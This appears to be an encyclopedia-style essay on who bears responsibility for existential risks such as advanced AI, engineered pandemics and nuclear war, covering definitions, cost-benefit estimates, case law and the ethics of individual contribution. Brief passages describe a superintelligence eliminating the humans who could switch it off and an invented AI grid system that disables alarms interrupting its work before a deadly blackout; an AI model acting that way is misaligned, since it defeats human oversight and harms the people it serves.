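# Individual and State Responsibility for Existential Risks such as Advanced AI

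## What existential risk is and what it means to be responsible for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Common examples are advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risks are the most extreme kind of global catastrophic risk, a wider class that includes any risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. People disagree about who ought to reduce existential risks, partly because they disagree about facts, chiefly who creates the risks and who can stop them, and partly because the word "responsible" has several senses.

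### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he narrowed annihilation to premature extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the reason in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

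The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Luke Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects that humanity's "potential" depends on one's values. Bostrom ties it to technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, so a world that chose to stop growing and lived well within ecological limits would count as an existential catastrophe. Kemp would study extinction and mass death separately and leave the worth of distant futures to ethics. His objection matters in practice because a legislature can far more easily task an agency with preventing extinction than with protecting a potential that nobody can agree how to describe.

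The US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), as the potential for human extinction only. The same law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. A permanent world regime of the kind Bostrom describes would be an existential catastrophe under his definition but at most a global catastrophe under US law.

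Nuclear war shows the difference between the two categories. Kemp cites estimates that a full-scale war could cause more than five billion casualties. Even if all of them died, some three billion people would remain, and the war would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors later died out or never rebuilt. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because killing everyone would also destroy all the history that the survivors and their descendants would have had.

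Engineered disease could pose an existential risk if someone deliberately released a pathogen altered to spread or kill more widely. A 2017 paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, roughly estimated this risk. Earlier studies of biological and chemical terrorism suggested that each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack about three times less likely. Extending that pattern gives a chance of about 0.000014 that a given attack would kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that one in ten such disasters would end in extinction, the annual extinction risk is roughly 1.4 in a million. The estimate extrapolates from small attacks to an unprecedented one, and it holds only if future attackers resemble past ones.

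In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two routes by which AI could lead to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) pursues a badly chosen goal and eliminates the humans who could switch it off. On the "accumulative" route, lesser harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The distinction matters for responsibility because a takeover might trace back to a single laboratory, while accumulated harms would have thousands of contributors, few of whom did anything that looked catastrophic at the time.

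### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which the chapter *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. Hart also included liability, such as to punishment, and capacity, which was in doubt because people thought the captain might be insane.

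Four senses matter most for existential risk:

- **Causal responsibility** is having helped to bring a risk about.
- **Task responsibility**, which Hart called role-responsibility, is being the person or body whose job it is to deal with a risk.
- A **moral duty** is what someone ought to do about a risk, whether or not it is their job.
- **Accountability** is having to answer for a failure and bear its consequences.

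Writers on AI use similar lists. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, reports one from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which expresses responsibility as a task with the question: whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about this? The present tense is useful because someone can be responsible for a task long before anything has gone wrong.

An invented case shows how much the senses of responsibility can differ. A company sells an AI system that balances the load on electricity grids in thirty countries. In testing, its engineers notice that the system sometimes disables alarms that would interrupt its work, and the managers release it anyway. A regulator has the legal power to demand the test results and never asks for them. The minister in charge has halved the regulator's staff. A voter supported the minister's party because of its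 pensions policy. One January the system shuts the grids down for nine days, and 200,000 people die.

| | Causal responsibility | Task responsibility | Moral duty | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Direct: built and released the system | Testing its product and fixing faults | To hold back a system with a known fault | Lawsuits, fines, perhaps prosecution |
| Regulator | By omission: could have stopped the release | Checking systems of exactly this kind | To use the powers it had | A public inquiry; officials may lose their posts |
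| Minister | Indirect: weakened the regulator | Making sure the regulator can do its work | To consider the danger before cutting staff | Answers to parliament and may have to resign |
| Voter | Close to none: one vote among millions | None | Open to dispute | None: no court or parliament can call a voter to answer |

The regulator did nothing, so on a strict view of causation it caused nothing, but it failed at its task more clearly than anyone else in the table. The minister would have to answer for that failure even if she had left the staff alone. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be vicariously responsible for a harm without having helped cause it. The voter's responsibility depends entirely on the moral question. She had no task and will face no inquiry, but she may still have had a duty to find out what the parties proposed to do about AI.

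The AI system has no row. It was certainly a cause of the deaths, but *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) assumes that such a system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything, so blaming it does not settle whether the people around it are responsible.

Existential risk also poses a particular problem for accountability because extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, whereas courts, a parliament and an electorate still exist after the blackout. Bostrom similarly argues that policymakers cannot watch what happens and then improve the rules when there is no chance to learn from failure. Accountability for existential risk must therefore apply to conduct before the disaster, such as managers ignoring a test result or officials not using a legal power.

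### Who produces the risks

Kemp argues that a few powerful organisations, not humanity at large, create most of the danger. His most detailed evidence concerns climate change. Ten countries account for over 75% of cumulative emissions. Between 1990 and 2015 the richest 1% of people produced 15% of emissions and the richest 10% produced 52%. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades funding doubt about climate science and lobbying against regulation, and he writes that ExxonMobil and others spread the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers. He extends the argument to every man-made catastrophic hazard, claiming that a small set of "Agents of Doom" produces the threat and obstructs society's response to it. In remarks reprinted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he applies this to nuclear weapons and AI, and names the military-industrial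 complex and big technology companies alongside the fossil-fuel industry.

The climate figures support Kemp's claim less well than they seem to, because a tenth of humanity is more than 700 million people, too many to count as a small elite, and a country's emissions include those of its ordinary residents. Nuclear weapons and AI fit his claim better, because no household can build a warhead or train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Kemp finds hope in this concentration because intervening with a few producers is easier than intervening with billions of people, but he also says those producers are the best placed to block intervention.

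Deliberate attacks need separate treatment because a single fanatic might want a catastrophe that no company or government wants. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological threat. They model an attack as a chain of N steps, from intent to release, all of which the attacker must complete. Their result depends on two assumptions. The first is that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The second is that the chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weak, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strong.

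If an actor passes each step with probability p, and the steps are equally hard and independent, the chance of completing the chain is p^N. In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If they all attempted a seven-step attack, the weak actors would average 0.001 successes in total and the strong actors about 4.8. A successful attack would then almost certainly come from a strong actor, which is Sandberg and Nelson's main finding. With two steps, the weak actors would average 100 successes and the strong actors about 8. The weak actors would overtake the strong ones when the chain shrank from four steps to three.

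Their result is about who would be behind an attack if one occurred, not how likely an attack is. A government able to carry one out may have strong reasons not to.

Cheaper technology could make it easier for a small group to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom warned in 2013 of a "black ball", a discovery that is easy to use, causes extreme harm and allows no effective defence. He wrote that the atomic bomb might have been one if it had not required rare and expensive fissile material. The deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five people, but the essay *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* predicts that causing a catastrophic pandemic will take less and less knowledge, talent and money, partly because an AI model without safeguards could coach an attacker. If so, extrapolating from past attacks, as the 2017 paper does, will understate the danger.

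Some evidence supports this reply, but it is not strong. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the abilities of ESM3, an AI model for biology, with a seven-step chain and judges that the model could make four of the steps easier, though the authors call this judgement subjective. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sceptics at first replied that chatbots could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not.

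Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step limits attackers most, so a new tool is better judged by whether it removes that step than by how many steps it eases. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance of completing each of six steps and a 0.1% chance of completing the seventh. The chance of completing all seven is about 1 in 1,900. Making the six easier steps certain improves it only to 1 in 1,000, whereas raising the hardest step to 90% improves it to nearly 1 in 2. Whoever controls the hardest step, such as a firm that makes biological material to order, therefore has a large influence on how many people can become dangerous.

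### Citizens, special roles, companies and states

Individuals' power over a risk varies so much that the phrase "individual responsibility" is too coarse. A private citizen is someone who holds no office or job that gives them special power over a particular risk. In the blackout case, the voter is a private citizen, but the engineer who saw the alarms go offline is not. The same engineer is a private citizen with respect to nuclear war.

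People with special roles, such as those in laboratories and armed forces, often have duties that the general public does not. *Unmet Expectations*, which reports a survey of life scientists, summarises international guidance on biological research, under which researchers should follow safety rules even when unsupervised and act on their own initiative where no rules yet exist.

Companies can create larger risks than any individual could, and they answer to their owners and to the law. States write that law, but they also create risks themselves, most obviously by keeping nuclear arsenals, so a state may be responsible for controlling a danger it helped to cause.

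### Public goods and free riding

All these actors face the same incentive problem. Safety from existential catastrophe is a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. Economists expect people to supply too little of such goods voluntarily.

In a hypothetical world of 100 equal countries, each can spend $10 billion on a safety programme that is worth $1 billion to every country, including the one that pays. Each programme brings the world $100 billion in benefits, but the country that pays for it ends up $9 billion worse off. If all 100 countries pay, each comes out $90 billion ahead. If 99 pay and one refuses, the one that refuses gains $99 billion at no cost. Whatever the others do, each country does better by letting them pay, which economists call free riding. If every country reasons this way, none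 pays and each forgoes the $90 billion gain.

The same arithmetic applies to 100 citizens deciding whether to give money or time. The case against paying alone weakens when one actor is large. A country with twelve times the usual share of the benefit would get back $12 billion on its $10 billion and could sensibly pay alone. One willing country can also address some risks by itself. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids for the whole world. An agreement to give up a dangerous line of research is harder, because a single country that breaks it could cancel the benefit for everyone.

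The shortfall is worse because most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction do not exist yet and have no way to pay for their share. Bostrom argues that even a world government would capture only the small part of the value that goes to people now alive.

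## Why the state is held responsible

The usual argument for giving states the task of reducing existential risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety from existential risk is a public good, so people acting separately will pay for too little of it.
2. Only states can levy taxes, compel companies and individuals to follow safety rules, and negotiate treaties.
3. States owe the people under their authority protection from threats to their lives.
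4. The task of reducing existential risk therefore belongs to states.

The first premise is the free-rider problem already described. Shulman and Thornley observe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that many people would benefit from a safer world, but it is in few people's interest to work for one.

The second premise is right about states' formal powers but easy to overstate. A charity can fund research, and a company can refuse a suspicious order, but neither can require others to do the same. A state can impose such requirements, but only within its own borders. An American law can't close a laboratory in another country without that country's help, which is why the premise needs to include treaties.

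Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Being the only one able to do something does not make a person responsible for doing it. The richest woman in a town may be the only resident who could pay for a new bridge, but nobody would call it her responsibility. A state's position is different if its people would want to pay for protection through their taxes, or if the law already requires the state to protect them. Economists have examined the first possibility, and courts have examined the second.

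### What a small cut in risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations are given no weight. They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to judge rules on road safety and pollution. To compare lives with costs, the agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that can be expected to save one of them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million.

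US agencies infer the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often ask people directly. The value does not put a price on any particular person's life. The US Coast Guard explains its figure of $13.2 million as roughly $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025, an increase that reflects inflation and higher incomes.

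Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year package of measures. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and research on AI safety. They estimate the cost at $319.6 billion and round it up to $400 billion. Almost $300 billion of the estimate is for biological risks, with $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit to the United States as follows:

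1. They judge that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of them. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expected value, meaning the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.
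4. At $7 million per statistical life, near the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Economists discount later benefits because money has other uses in the meantime. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion, today.

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost, counting only American lives. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to living Americans, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, would be enough to justify the package.

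Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| $11.8 million per statistical life | $1.09 trillion | $2.70 |
| 3% discount rate | $945 billion | $2.40 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8.10 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million and 3% together | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

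The 7% discount rate is cautious but not obsolete. *Circular A-4* (2025) describes the US government's adoption of a central rate of 2% in 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the government withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version.

The reduction in risk matters more, but it is a guess, because nobody has a way to measure it. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They imagine 1,000 worlds that fit everything now known about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth.

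Toby Ord, the philosopher whose *The Precipice* (2020) supplied Thornley and Shulman's risk estimates, objected that a finance ministry would judge each measure separately, and that a bundle that passes only narrowly on average probably contains measures that fail. He added that the United Kingdom has about a fifth of the US population and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same cut in risk would be worth only about $26 billion to the UK. Thornley answered that he and Shulman had chosen cautious inputs throughout, and that smaller countries could share the cost.

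Splitting up the package weakens the case for it less than Ord suggests. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come roughly once a century, a yearly risk of 1%, so the measures would have to remove about a fifth of that risk to justify their cost. Whether they would is still a judgement, but it concerns a kind of disaster that has happened before. The AI research costs so little that it would pay for itself if it cut the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

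### How old the AI estimates are

Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade would then be about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They use the 17% to present a cut of 0.1 percentage points as modest, about an eighteenth of the risk in a decade, and not to calculate the $646 billion.

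Ord published his figure for AI in 2020. Shulman and Thornley also cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated a risk above 10% by 2070, and a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. A survey of more than 2,500 researchers, published in 2024, produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

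All of these estimates predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The 2022 respondents together gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2059, and progress was already faster than forecast when they answered. If such machines arrive much sooner, more of the century's risk falls in this decade than if it were spread evenly. The total risk could still be higher or lower than Ord thought, because earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare but is weak evidence of how hard the systems will be to control.

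In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a purely selfish population should spend on reducing AI risk. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main case, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years, half of that risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

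Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In his main case, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% cuts optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Someone who thinks AI risk is that low, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, can accept Jones's economics and still reject the spending.

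The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further than Jones, calculating in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that even at AI experts' lowest risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises such work for assuming that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them.

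Such results also cannot simply be added up. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each measure would be worth its cost on its own. Each measure leaves people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Spending 15% of a country's income on each of seven threats, for example, would take more than its entire income.

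Shulman and Thornley concede that governments will not be easy to persuade, since many people find the danger hard to grasp and politicians have little incentive to act on it. They still think their proposal is particularly feasible, partly because cost-benefit analysis is already routine. That reason looks weaker since January 2026, when the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the method, called the use of a zero value "unprecedented" in comments published by Newsday. Officials who reject estimates of deaths from soot as too uncertain are unlikely to accept rougher estimates of the risk from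 AI.

### How much to ask for the sake of future people

Many people who work on existential risk are longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. They commonly argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives, so preventing it matters more than almost anything else. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from present people for tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers not to develop risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

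They also argue that little would be lost by asking for less, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces risk by less. In their example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

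"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that governments should spend whatever citizens are willing to give on things that mainly help future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. An average of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion. On this view, longtermists could try to persuade citizens to give more, but they should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to give.

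Ord replied that longtermism does not have to demand vast sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force some people to give up for others. In *The Precipice*, he proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target. He also objected to any suggestion that arguing on behalf of future people is undemocratic. Elected leaders may act on ideals as well as on voters' interests, and people admire some leaders for moving ahead of public opinion, as when slavery was ended.

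Thornley accepted that moderate versions of longtermism exist. His practical objection was that a government cannot use them to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. Cost-benefit analysis can provide that number, at least in principle. Ord seems right that longtermism need not be extreme, and Thornley seems right that a treasury needs a number, though its accuracy will depend on the guess about risk used to calculate it.

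### What the law requires

Even if protection is worth the money, a state might not owe it to anyone. European judges have gone furthest in finding such a duty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights reads it as requiring governments to protect life as well as not take it.

The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a slum, and the resulting landslide killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. According to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a report two years earlier had found that the site broke regulations and exposed the residents to several hazards. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state must take appropriate steps to safeguard life in any activity, public or private, and above all in dangerous industries. E-Law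 Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey* explains that the state's primary duty is to set up laws and an administration that deter threats to life.

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the duty to a natural hazard. The Council of Europe notes that mudslides had struck the area around the town of Tyrnauz every year since 1937. Residents complained that officials had ignored warnings before a large mudslide in July 2000, and the Court found that Russia had violated the right to life. The duty is limited, however, because the Court allows governments wide discretion over how they protect people. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), it repeated that judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities that have to choose between priorities.

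The Court extended this reasoning to climate change in KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules, including a quantified limit on national emissions. The judges required only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not proof that Swiss action would have prevented it.

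The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite position in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his son, Joshua DeShaney, and left the boy in his care. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the Due Process Clause limits the state's power to deprive people of life and liberty but does not require it to protect them from one another. The majority made an exception for people in state custody and noted that Wisconsin could create a broader duty through its own law.

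Americans have little constitutional basis for suing a government that fails to regulate a dangerous AI company. The government's duty to protect them comes mainly from legislation, which a later Congress can repeal.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. This duty includes regulating private companies. The standard is due diligence, which requires serious effort but not success, and it demands more of states with greater means. A state that falls short may commit an internationally wrongful act and owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, but governments and courts treat the Court's reading of international law as authoritative.

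### Applying the law to a harm that has never happened

Neither an AI takeover nor an engineered pandemic that kills billions has ever happened, which weakens any lawsuit over these risks in several ways. Foreseeability is the smallest difficulty, because officials can be at fault for ignoring experts before the first disaster. In *Öneryıldız*, the warning came from a report, but that report concerned one site with identifiable hazards. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely and how it would happen, whereas climate scientists agree on the main mechanism of global warming. A claim about engineered pandemics would be stronger than one about AI, because natural pandemics and laboratory leaks have already happened.

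Finding someone who can sue is harder. Öneryıldız could sue over the deaths of nine relatives. In the Swiss case, the Court rejected the individual women's claims because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough. It heard the association's claim only because of the special features of climate change. A danger that threatens everyone equally gives no one an unusually strong claim, and extinction would leave no survivors to bring a case afterwards.

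Even a successful claimant could not expect a judge to order Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, because European judges leave priorities and budgets largely to governments. A duty to have rules for dangerous technologies, inspect the companies that build them and act on credible warnings is much easier to apply to advanced AI. In the invented blackout case, the regulator had the power to see the test results but never asked for them, so it would be in a weak position before the European Court.

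The international opinion also carries over to AI only in part. It concerns the environment, so a government would have to argue by analogy that a state must prevent its companies from endangering other countries with AI. The analogy is reasonable, since in both cases people abroad bear a risk they cannot control, but the opinion does not settle whether the duty extends to AI.

### Free riding between states

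Giving the task to states does not end free riding, as the example of the 100 countries showed. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would benefit by $646 billion, which is too little for it to pay alone. If an allied bloc had the same population and valued safety equally, the two could split the bill. Each would pay $500 billion and gain a net $146 billion, and neither could free ride because the measure would fail unless both paid. With a third such bloc, any two could fund the measure, and the one that held out would get the full $646 billion benefit without paying.

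This is a serious obstacle to the most expensive measures, but it excuses states less than it seems to. The $400 billion package is worth its cost to the United States even if no other country contributes. Where a measure does need partners, states have the further task of using the powers in the second premise to negotiate an agreement in which each pays on condition that the others do. Judges have also been unsympathetic to governments that blame one another. In the Swiss case, the European Court rejected the argument that one country's share is too small to matter.

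The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes its success partly to an analysis showing that the United States would gain by cutting those chemicals even if no other country did, and would gain more if others joined. Ord cautions that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would benefit. AI may be one of the harder cases. Shulman and Thornley expect countries racing to build powerful systems to cut corners on safety, and they expect the developers who most underestimate the danger to be the most likely to go ahead.

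### States that create the risks

Causing a danger normally adds to one's obligation to deal with it. States built the nuclear arsenals and have run biological weapons programmes, which strengthens their duty to protect people from such risks, even if it can seem perverse to make them guardians. In Öneryıldız, the rubbish tip was under the authorities' own control, according to InforMEA's case summary, and this did not help Turkey's case. Even in the United States, many lower courts have read DeShaney as leaving room for claims where officials themselves created or increased the danger.

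The case for state responsibility is stronger as an argument about competence, because no private body can take a country's missiles off high alert. Some of the measures that only governments can take are also cheap. Shulman and Thornley expect their whole list for reducing nuclear risk to cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. But a government that regards a weapon as essential to its security will not judge the risk impartially, so courts, legislatures and other states need some power to check it.

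### Making the creators pay

The state would still be responsible for reducing existential risk even if those who create the risk paid for the work. If a few companies and governments produce most of the danger, as Kemp argues, it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay. Jones notes that AI laboratories do not bear the huge costs they impose on others, and asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would put the burden on those who create the risk, but a legislature would have to pass it and an agency would have to collect it.

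Lawsuits after a catastrophe cannot replace state action beforehand. A catastrophe that killed 5/9 of Americans would cause losses of about $1,300 trillion at $7 million per statistical life. That is many times what any company could pay, and the courts might not survive to order payment. A company that can lose no more than its own assets has too little reason to avoid a disaster of that size. The state therefore has to make companies pay for the risk in advance, through taxes, compulsory insurance or the cost of meeting safety rules. Some creators of risk, such as a terrorist group with no assets or a laboratory in a country that refuses to cooperate, cannot be made to pay, so the public bears the cost of guarding against them.

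## Whether one person can have a duty to reduce existential risk

Private citizens may have a moral duty to help reduce existential risk even if the task belongs to states. People who deny this usually argue that one person's efforts change nothing. Philosophers have developed that argument mainly for climate change and factory farming, where millions of people each contribute a little. The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a catastrophe that either happens or does not.

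### The argument from futility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever I do about existential risk will almost certainly change nothing.
2. I have no duty to do what changes nothing.
3. I therefore have no duty to do anything about existential risk.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, made a well-known argument of this kind about global warming. He asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun, and found no defensible moral principle that forbids it. No storm or heatwave can be traced to that one drive, so nobody would be better off if the driver stayed at home. He compared the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood.

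Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, applies the argument to a case of extinction. An asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people can destroy it only if everyone travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at the same moment. Someone with good reason to expect everybody else to go must go too, but if far too few people will turn up, she may spend her last days with her family instead. Budolfson thinks she may stay at home even if each shot would delay the end of the world by a thousandth of a second.

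The second premise is false as it stands. Stealing a bicycle is wrong even if someone else would have stolen it, and joining in a beating is wrong even if the victim would have suffered just as much otherwise. Budolfson therefore restricts the premise to acts that require a significant sacrifice, do others no significant good and can be left undone without violating anyone's rights. He also assumes that most people are not doing their part, since refusing to contribute when almost everyone else does is free riding. When almost no one contributes, refusing is only, in his words, "refusing to be a sucker". The restricted argument no longer excuses people from acts that require little sacrifice, such as voting or signing a petition.

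### A small chance of a large effect

The words "almost certainly" in the first premise leave open a small chance of preventing something terrible, and that chance may be worth a good deal. Parfit reasoned this way about voting. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies the idea to collective action in general. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more suffers.

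If n people's acts together cause a harm of size B, and each act is equally likely to be the trigger, each act has an expected harm of B/n. When n is larger, each act is less likely to be the trigger, but the total harm is usually larger too, so the expected harm of each act need not shrink.

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (Budolfson 2018) objects that the chance of one person's act making a difference is often far below 1/n. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this can be practically sure that his purchase will not be the 18,001st. Real supply chains have similar slack, and so do elections in which one candidate has a safe lead.

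Some acts may have no chance of making a difference. Kagan describes a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. He admits that expected value gives no reason to avoid flipping a switch if no single flip can change how the victim feels.

Budolfson's objection shows that one person's chance of making a difference can't simply be assumed to be 1/n, but it doesn't refute expected-value reasoning. Anyone who uses that reasoning has to estimate the chance from what is known about the actual mechanism, as researchers have done for American elections.

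### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, accepts that many acts make no difference to the outcome but argues that they can still be useful. Her example is a person who votes for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of office. Such a voter usually sees her ballot as a small step towards that result, without expecting it to decide the election, and Nefsky argues that she is right. On her view, an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. Some contributions are still superfluous, so Nefsky needs a way to distinguish acts that help from acts that are merely involved, without asking which acts were decisive.

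She concludes that the duty to help is "imperfect", Kant's term for a duty that people must fulfil often enough over time but not on every occasion. A citizen who skips one election has not necessarily failed in such a duty, but one who never does anything to fulfil it has.

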